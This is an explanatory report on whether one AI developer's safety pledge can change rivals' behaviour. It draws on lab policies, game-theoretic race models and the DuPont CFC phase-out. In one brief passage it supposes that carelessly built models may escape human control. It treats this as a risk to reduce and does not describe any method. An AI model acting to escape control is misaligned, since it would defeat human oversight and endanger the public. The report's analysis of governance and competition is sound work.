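# Can one AI developer's safety pledge change what its rivals do?

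## What a unilateral safety pledge is and how it could change rivals' conduct

A unilateral safety pledge is a public commitment to restraint that one company makes whether or not its rivals do the same. In artificial intelligence, such pledges come from frontier developers, or labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Labs have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to hold a model back until safeguards are ready, and to let outsiders inspect their work. Keeping these promises takes time and money, and people disagree about how they affect other labs. Rivals might feel pressure to match a pledge, or they might ignore it and take customers, and eventually the lead, from the company that made it.

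In September 2026 Anthropic committed to give independent evaluators the access of an employee, with desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The pledge was unilateral because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else to agree. A conditional pledge binds only if rivals accept the same limit, or lapses if they do not. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, but it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In a joint pledge, several companies make a commitment together. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia did this on September 29, 2026, when they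 signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page pact on controls and audits. Basu (2026) called the pact deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Many real pledges fall between unilateral and conditional. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks and finds that at least six take rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's framework is a scaling policy, a document that ties further training or release of models to safeguards at stated capability levels. Such a policy may also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are not ready. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy let the company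 loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the company could do so whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Joint pledges have an extra difficulty, since rivals who agree to slow down may break competition law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs can discuss safety. The European Union could not easily grant one, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin noted. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a formal race model from 2026, predicts that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold anyway.

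A pledge restrains different things depending on which stage of a model's life it covers. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training refines the result for particular tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with a growing share of recent progress. Both phases adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Release means letting people outside the company use the model. Most frontier labs keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can tighten safeguards later or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the developer can no longer revise choices made in training and that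 copies are hard to trace.

Delaying pretraining is a greater sacrifice than delaying release, because a lab that delays release still has the finished model and can use it in-house. Delaying pretraining is also closer to what Amodei calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage about such a delay by Anthropic, of at least six weeks before its next pretraining run.

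### How one lab's pledge could raise other labs' standards

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls it the race to the top, in which firms compete by raising their safety standards to win staff, customers or public trust. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his theory, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push everyone else to adopt it.

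Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts, he asks the new hire to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies nearly always start to take a much greater interest in X. The reasoning makes sense, because a small number of researchers can make a large difference to a lab, and a lab that keeps losing them to the same competitor over the same practice has reason to adopt it. But this is the recollection of Anthropic's chief executive, and he names neither a practice nor a company that changed its mind.

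In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes this dynamic but worries that it could mislead rivals about what recruits want. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a safety practice whether or not they care about it. The rival's false impression would raise standards just as effectively as a true one, at least until the rival noticed that adopting the practice had not helped it hire anybody.

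Pressure from customers is a less certain way for a pledge to change rivals' conduct. Williams and colleagues suggest that a firm with a reputation for safety may earn a "trust premium" with clients, partners and talented staff. That seems right for faults customers can see. If a model lies about its work, customers complain, and once one lab finds a fix, its competitors have to find one too. *Don't rely on a race to the top* concedes this point but argues against relying on such pressure. Customers have less reason to demand safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen, because they bear almost none of that risk but do bear the inconvenience of the safeguards. Anthropic's biology filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *"I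 take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

Amodei says only that a similar dynamic sometimes occurs with the press. Presumably a published promise gives reporters something to ask the other labs about. He also expects detailed public risk analyses to improve society's oversight of the whole industry.

A developer can also influence rivals without pressuring them, by publishing its safety techniques. In a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings to explain its behavior. Anthropic funded a team for years while the work had no commercial value, and published all of it so that others could benefit. Free methods make it less expensive for a lab to be cautious, even if it doesn't want to imitate Anthropic.

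Lawmakers can also turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty. If they are told that a rule is unworkable, they can point to a company already following it. Labs began publishing their risk protocols by choice, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires model builders to disclose them, as CIO Dive reported. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its safety practices to that law and to the European Union's code of practice. Amodei now deliberately uses voluntary practice to influence legislation. His November essay proposes five principles for federal legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken to start following them before any such law exists.

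How much a lab can influence its rivals depends on where it stands in the field. In October 2026 Amodei said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. In November he said it still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not the leader. He also admitted "a real tension", because being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz uses this admission to argue that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a lab has less excuse for trying to be first if it can influence rivals from second place.

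### How a pledge could fail or backfire

The obvious drawback is displacement, in which work, customers or influence pass to a less cautious rival when one firm holds back. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how this could happen under a proposal that labs let hostile outsiders try to replicate their safety claims. A lab that accepts pays for disclosure, documentation and review, gets nothing in return while others refuse, and loses speed in a market where speed brings funding, staff and customers. The paper calls this a first-mover disadvantage and says labs are unlikely to volunteer.

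Displacement also leads to a loss of influence, which is a bigger problem for the theory. Anthropic gets attention from recruits, customers, reporters and legislators partly because its models are among the best. If restraint makes the lab lose that position, all the channels in Amodei's account weaken together, including those meant to make rivals restrain themselves.

A pledge can also do harm even when the company keeps it fully. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Engineers had recorded erosion in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s O-ring seals for years before it broke up in 1986, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. A lab that passes its own evaluations and then releases a model without incident may be reassured in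 the same way, and so may the public. Their evidence is an analogy with three disasters, chosen because they are well documented. It shows how false reassurance arises, but not how often it leads to harm.

The same paper describes how a weak standard can come to count as good enough. A young technology has no mature standard to measure against, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. A pledge that every rival copies could set that baseline too low, and the more widely it was copied, the harder it would be to revise. This is close to Mowshowitz's main objection, that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate.

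The same mechanisms can also lower standards. In a race to the bottom, firms cut safety effort to avoid falling behind, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) holds that when one lab weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Conditional pledges make this easier. Williams and colleagues point out that a clause allowing a company to match a laxer rival lets the least responsible developer set the baseline for everyone. OpenAI tries to limit the damage by promising to stay more protective than the rival in question, but a series of small reductions, each defensible on its own, could still add up. The first reduction might even rest on a mistaken belief that a rival is laxer than it is, since labs keep some safeguards confidential and outsiders cannot see all of them from a model's behaviour.

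### The safety ceiling and the safety floor

The safety ceiling is the strictest safety standard that any frontier developer actually follows. The safety floor is the weakest standard that any of them follows, or the minimum the law requires. Suppose there are three frontier labs, and the number of weeks each spends on safety testing before a release is a crude measure of its standard.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Ceiling | Floor |
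|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| A loosens its rules to match B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A keeps its rules and drops behind the frontier | 12, but no longer at the frontier | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B moves up to 9, then A loosens to match | 9 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

Lab A can lower the ceiling from twelve weeks to six by giving up its rules. Anthropic moved in that direction in February 2026, when it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But the ceiling can fall just as far if Lab A keeps every promise. A spends six more weeks than B on each model. Suppose A starts with a twelve-week lead, meaning its best model is twelve weeks ahead of the next developer's. If each six-week delay pushes back A's next model by the same amount, the lead is gone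 after two models. Some models later, A is no longer at the frontier, and the strictest standard there is B's six weeks.

Real labs would fall behind more slowly than this, because they can pretrain one model while testing another. But their leads are small. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lab C does two weeks of testing throughout. For a danger that one careless developer can cause alone, C's conduct may matter more than anything A does. *Don't rely on a race to the top* therefore argues for raising the minimum standard by other means, because pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. A's caution still reduces the danger, even if C never changes. Suppose each carelessly built model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control. With two such models, the chance that at least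 one will escape is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, so A roughly halves the danger by staying careful.

In the table's last row, A's pledge leads B to increase to nine weeks before A breaks the pledge. The ceiling ends lower than it began but higher than the six weeks B would have done on its own. Whether a broken pledge did any good therefore depends on what B would have done without it.

### Four tests for each case

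For each case, the following sections examine whether rivals adopted the pledge's words, whether they adopted the practice, whether the change lasted, and whether it would have happened anyway.

Rivals can quickly make similar pledges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within a day that his company would match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such policies.

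A developer's practice is harder to observe than its pledge. Evidence of it would include giving an evaluator access, delaying a release, or keeping a model internal. A published policy is weak evidence by itself. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the leadership can approve or reject them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticizes labs for defining what safety means, judging whether they have met their own standard, and interpreting the results.

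Checking whether a practice lasted partly means comparing successive versions of the documents, which labs revise on their own authority. Some revisions weaken commitments and others strengthen them. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still wrote that some measures would have limited value unless the whole field applied them. A promise also has little chance to fail until keeping it requires a sacrifice, so the years before then are weak evidence of its strength.

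The last question is the hardest, because nobody can observe the same industry without the pledge. There are only a dozen or so companies to compare, and the same events affect all of them at once. For example, Amodei said at CFR that the other companies followed Anthropic's scaling policy within a few months. But METR says that it introduced the idea in 2023, before Anthropic piloted it that September, and governments were collecting safety commitments from the labs in the same period. A company that published a policy in 2024 could have been following Anthropic, METR, a government or advice from its own lawyers, and its policy would have looked much the same in each case.

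Even the one-day response on evaluators is ambiguous. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks, so Anthropic may have changed OpenAI's mind or just announced first. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a rival copied an arbitrary detail of the pledge, acted before any government asked it to, or had staff who later explained why it acted. Claims of displacement need the same scrutiny, since a customer who leaves after a refusal may already have been planning to leave over price.

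## What race models predict when one developer slows down

Formal models can compare the same AI race with and without a safety pledge, which is impossible in the real industry. Economists and game theorists have been building such models since at least 2013. They give each lab a choice between caution and speed, assign a payoff to every combination of choices, and work out what each lab would do to get the best result for itself. Most of the numbers are assumptions, so the models can't forecast how rivals will respond to a real pledge. They are more useful for identifying which features of the industry the response depends on.

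### Two labs and two payoff tables

Suppose Lab A and Lab B each choose once whether to be careful or go fast. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, each does better by going fast, whatever the other does. If A is careful, B gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If A goes fast, B gets 1 point by going fast and 0 by being careful. A faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by being careful. If A makes a pledge of caution that it cannot break, B still does best by going fast, so the pledge doesn't change what B does. A ends up with 0 points instead of 1, and B with 4 instead of 1.

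Now change one number, so that going fast against a careful rival is worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Each lab prefers caution if the other is careful and speed if the other is fast, so the outcome depends on what each expects. Let p be the probability B assigns to A being careful. B's expected payoff is then 3p from caution and 2p + (1 − p) from speed, so B chooses caution when p is above one half. A believable pledge that raises p from 30% to 70% switches B from speed to caution without changing any payoff.

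In the prisoner's dilemma, a pledge has to change the payoffs too. Amodei's "race to the top" argument amounts to a claim that it does. If B loses more than one point by looking like the less careful lab, whether through lost recruits, lost customers or regulation, the 4 in the first table drops below 3 and B would rather match a careful rival.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, worked out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) which changes to such a table make cooperation more likely. A lab has more reason to be careful if it is more confident that others will be, values everyone being careful more highly, loses less by being careful alone, gains less by racing against a careful rival, or expects to suffer more when everyone races. Changes in the payoffs can substitute for trust. In the second table, if the payoff for being careful alone rises from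 0 to 0.5, B needs only a one-third chance that A will be careful, instead of one half.

A pledge works mainly by changing how much labs trust each other. Askell and colleagues warn that changes in trust can feed on themselves, because when one lab visibly trusts its rival more or less, the rival responds in kind. They look to product liability, regulation and customers to change the payoffs themselves, and think these forces are the most likely reason that drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

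The pessimistic scenarios in race models assume at least a moderate advantage from being first. If latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, a lab loses less by being cautious. In these models, close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a small amount of corner-cutting can then decide who leads. This is a problem for today's labs, whose leads are short. But Askell and colleagues think a payoff table for a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because labs face these choices repeatedly and can build trust early and fear retaliation later.

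### When the leader spends its lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. A team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

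When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose Lab A has capability 0.8, Lab B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. A's lead is 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. To overtake, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff just under 0.2. If B lets A win, it has a 50% chance of getting 0.4, which is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. B would gain by overtaking if A were any more careful, so A stops at 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

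Armstrong and colleagues do not consider pledges, but their rules determine what would happen if A bound itself to a higher safety level.

| A's safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, without a pledge | A | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6, pledged | B | just under 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9, pledged | B | just under 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9, pledged, with a Lab C at capability 0.45 | B | about 0.08 | 92% |

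A loses the race in every row with a pledge. A modest pledge makes the world more dangerous, because B has to cut its own safety a lot to overtake A. A strict pledge slows A so much that B can overtake and still be more careful than A would have been without the pledge. That benefit disappears if a third lab, C, is close behind B. C would cut its safety below B's, B would respond with cuts of its own, and the two would continue until C had nothing to gain by overtaking. In this model, the effect of a leader's pledge depends heavily on how close together the labs behind it are, and today's leads are short enough to make the last row worrying.

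The model assumes a single race in which one team wins, all the danger comes from that team, and nobody can respond afterwards. Real labs release one AI model after another, and more than one lab can do harm. The assumption that a disaster hurts every team is more realistic, at least for the catastrophes that worry the labs most.

More enmity always raises the risk in this model. When two teams are at maximum enmity with μ = 1 and each knows the other's capability, the average chance of disaster is 67%. Halving enmity lowers it to 42%, while increasing the number of teams to five at maximum enmity raises it to 83%. (Extra teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting.) A pledge that made rivals less hostile could therefore help even if it didn't change their safety rules. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust,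 sharing discoveries and merging projects for the same reason.

Information can also be harmful in this model. Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams at maximum enmity, this ignorance lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%, because neither team can discover that its rival is close and take extra risks in response.

### What one lab's restraint achieves in newer models

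*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how much one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down alone. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When they race, each spends 50% on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If Lab 1 alone cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three labs jointly, the other two cut theirs to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule held all three labs to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

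When one lab slows down alone, most of the drop in risk comes directly from that lab's slowdown. If the other two had stayed at 50%, the model's formulas would put the risk at about 61%. Lab 1's near-stop therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and its influence on rivals for about four.

The rivals slow down because their prospects have improved. With Lab 1 almost out of contention, each has close to a one-half chance of the prize, up from a third. Each therefore has more to lose in a catastrophe, and an extra month of speed raises its expected payoff by about a tenth less than before. But if the prize is worth less than three times what a lab keeps by merely surviving, rivals respond to a small slowdown by Lab 1 by speeding up.

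The model resembles the real industry in having three labs and a shared catastrophe, but it leaves out recruits, customers and lawmakers. It therefore estimates what restraint would achieve without a race to the top. The labs also choose their research shares once and keep them, which rules out most of the ways real labs could respond. The 75% danger at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that danger is 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

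In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm is above the threshold, and the risk can grow as the leader moves further above it. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

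If the risk is low, both firms race, and they never pace together forever in any equilibrium where each firm responds only to the current state of the race. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can last. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in this middle range, where a slightly more capable firm starts right at the threshold and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a profit-maximizing leader refuse to slow down. The firms are in an assurance game, so whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do next.

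When risk is high, the leader in the model gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, because avoiding danger for that period is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up. A lab that believes the danger is great enough could therefore have a selfish reason for some restraint, whether or not anyone follows. Both firms in the model know the risk, but real labs disagree about it, and a lab that considers the danger small may keep racing while a more worried one slows down.

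In both models, a lab that slows down cannot develop safety methods for its rivals to use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player model of the race to artificial general intelligence, also assumes that players learn about safety at the same rate whatever they spend on it. A pause that produced useful published research would probably do better than these models suggest.

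### How a conditional pledge works

In a prisoner's dilemma that the labs play many times, a conditional pledge can succeed where an unconditional one fails. For example, the labs might face the payoffs in the first table with an 80% chance of another round after each one, which makes five rounds on average. A promises to be careful as long as B is, and to go fast permanently once it sees that B has broken the deal.

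| What B does | B's expected total |
|---|---|
| Stays careful | 15 |
| Goes fast, and A notices after one round | 8 |
| Goes fast, and A notices after four rounds | 13.9 |
| Goes fast, and A notices after five rounds | 15.1 |
| Goes fast, and A's pledge is unconditional | 20 |

A's threat to stop being careful keeps B careful, and an unconditional pledge removes that threat. But the threat works only if A finds out in time that B has cheated. With these numbers, B gains by cheating if it can hide it for just one extra round. A mistaken accusation would also end the deal, so a conditional pledge needs evidence that both sides accept.

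In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden work inside labs delays rivals' responses. They assume that a rival can see a model only when its developer deploys it. If the safety threshold rises at half the labs' top speed, a lab that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anybody can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, labs can sustain joint pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track a lab's internal progress. Anthropic's September 2026 pledge on evaluators would help rivals check on Anthropic, but for a conditional pledge, Anthropic would also need to see what its rivals were doing.

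Information about rivals' conduct is useful when developers can act on it in a later round. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information raises the risk, but the teams in their model learn about each other's capabilities rather than their conduct, and they choose only once, so no team can punish another.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries, and the same arithmetic applies to labs. In one example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if the other side catches it in time. It stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time passes 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. That is a low bar for monitoring, and a country that cheated when the chance was 32% would still get away with it 68% of the time.

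The longer a pause lasts, the faster inspections must catch cheating, because computing power keeps growing and a developer that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's main case, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years.

A conditional pledge may also never take effect. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*. In that paper's model, when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. If each finds out only after a delay, each would prefer to wait for confirmation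 that its rival has stopped, and in some equilibria neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a simplified version of the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low enough. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can even undo an agreement to stop immediately, because a firm loses less by waiting to see what its rival does.

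Two labs that each promise to stop after the other has stopped may both keep going. To avoid this, they need to agree on a date to stop, or one of them has to go first. Going first is especially risky in the *Racing to Ruin* model because a firm that stops can never resume. A real lab can end a pause, which limits the risk of going first.

### Pledges with and without punishment

Another group of models assumes that developers copy successful rivals instead of calculating their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (2019) provides the baseline model, in which safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development risks a setback that destroys the developer's gains. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone is better off developing unsafely when the risk of a setback is below 33%. Above 78%, developers learn to be safe on their own. Between those thresholds, everyone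 would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe developers do better individually, so others copy them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to this race. Before the race, two developers can agree to be safe. Some keep the agreement, and some of those also punish a partner who breaks it, which slows both the partner and themselves. Others sign and cheat. Some refuse to sign and race openly, while others refuse but are always safe. The developers who honour agreements are safe only if the other side signs too, so their pledges are conditional.

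When risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign a safety pledge, keep it and punish those who break it. Developers who stay safe whatever others do come to dominate only when the risk is higher. Unilateral caution therefore spreads mainly where it is already nearly in a developer's own interest. At low risk, developers who refuse to sign and race openly do best, and in this model racing is then also best for society. Punishment by an outside institution produces a similar pattern.

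Without punishment, a developer can gain a lot from a false pledge. With the paper's numbers, a cheat facing a developer that keeps its word collects about 152 points per round, while an open racer facing the same developer collects about 77, before deducting anything for setbacks or signing. The cheat earns more because its partner is careful and lets it win the prize alone. Han and colleagues found that cheats also appear when punishment hurts the punisher as much as the cheat.

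This suggests that a pledge needs enforcement, but the model doesn't closely match frontier labs. In the model, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it, whereas a catastrophe caused by one lab could hurt all of them. The model also assumes that developers imitate successful strategies within a population of 100, but there are only a dozen or so frontier developers. Finally, labs can't simply slow down a rival that cheats, as developers in the model can, though Han and colleagues mention damage to the cheat's public reputation as a possible substitute.

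Experiments with people also suggest that caution is conditional. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of one such game, which Domingos and Han designed. A safe choice moves a company forward 1 step, an unsafe choice moves it 1.5, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Over nine rounds, a company that is always unsafe would cover 13.5 steps, and one that is always safe would cover nine.

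That is mixed news for a leading lab that hopes to set an example. People respond to what their opponent does, but the players the leader most needs to persuade are behind it, and being behind encourages them to take risks. It is unclear how far this applies to AI company executives.

### A pause shorter or longer than the lead

Suppose Lab A is four months ahead of Lab B and stops developing new capabilities while B continues. If B relies entirely on its own research and keeps up a steady pace, A is still two months ahead after a two-month pause, but after a six-month pause B has been in front for two months.

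But a following lab may also copy the leader, from published research or by hiring its staff, and then it has less to copy as it gets closer. Gan derives a formula for this effect. Let u be the ratio of copying to own research in B's progress at the moment when A stops. The time B needs to catch up is the lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. For a four-month lead, this gives:

| Share of B's progress that comes from copying A | Time B needs to catch up | A's position after a two-month pause | A's position after a six-month pause |
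|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | Ahead | Behind |
| Half | 5.5 months | Ahead | Behind |
| Four-fifths | 8 months | Ahead | Ahead |

A lab can therefore pause for longer than its lead before rivals catch up, if they depend heavily on its work. In Gan's main case, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because copying initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. That figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurement, even for countries. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, although the gap may shrink.

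*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a similar rule in terms of probability. By its formulas, a front-runner that pauses alone is still more likely than not to win if its lead is larger than the speed advantage the other side gains by racing.

A leader can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe by pausing alone, if the pause is no longer than its lead. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27% if both do. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, while a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes its transition to AI that outperforms top human experts. If the follower remains dangerous until it completes the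 transition too, the risk after the 24-month joint pause is 79%.

If lab A has a four-month lead over lab B, it could also use part of that lead to find out what B will do. A could pause for two months and promise to extend the pause if B joined. If B refused, A would resume about two months ahead, or somewhat more if B had been copying A's work. If B accepted, both could pause for longer than either could safely manage alone. This works only if A knows how large its lead is and can tell whether B has really stopped. A third lab, C, must also be far enough behind that it wouldn't catch up with them during the pause.

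## Voluntary pledges outside AI: CFCs, chemical plants and banks

Race models mostly leave out the staff, customers and lawmakers who might push rivals to match a pledge. Companies in older industries faced all three groups when they made pledges, and enough time has passed to see what followed. In 1988 the US chemical company DuPont promised on its own to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. US chemical makers jointly promised in 1989 to run cleaner and safer plants, and an international group of banks promised in 2021 to cut the emissions they finance. The joint pledges are weaker evidence of how rivals respond to one company, but they show what happens when nobody enforces a promise and when members start to leave.

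### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks the sun's ultraviolet rays. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it lobbied to delay regulation, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*.

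DuPont itself decided whether the evidence was good enough. On February 22, 1988, three US senators challenged the company to keep its promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4 that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic cuts, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international team of scientists, announced that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont reversed itself on March 24 and said it would stop making CFCs entirely.

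This went well beyond the Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in September 1987 that required governments to cut CFC production to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs* (1993). DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and sold $600 million worth a year, according to *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, another Los Angeles Times report. But CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue (Falkner, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, 2005). A frontier lab that stopped developing new models would give up much more.

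Other companies and governments made similar commitments over the next two years. The table draws on Falkner, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, and a Los Angeles Times report about foam packaging, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | DuPont | Stop production, at first with no date |
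| April 1988 | 15 companies in the foam food-container industry | Stop using CFCs by the end of the year |
| By August 1988 | Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, two of the other four US producers | Stop production, with no date |
| December 1988 | Hoechst, the largest German producer | Support an eventual phase-out, with its own production to end by 1999 |
| March 1989 | The European Community, then the United States a day later | Phase out CFCs by 2000 |
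| April 1989 | Hoechst and Solvay, the only two German producers | Stop production by 1995 |
| June 1990 | Governments in the Montreal Protocol | Phase out the main CFCs by 2000 |

Some rivals followed less readily. A week after DuPont's announcement, a British minister told Parliament that ICI, a large UK producer, was rapidly increasing its investment in substitutes, but he did not mention a phase-out (Hansard, 1988). ICI and the French producer Atochem remained more cautious than Hoechst about dates.

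DuPont's pledge lasted. In 1991 the company brought forward its deadline for phasing out CFCs to 1996, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, and it later planned to stop in 1994. The US government then asked it to continue for an extra year, because 140 million cars had air conditioners that still needed CFCs.

### Would the others have stopped anyway?

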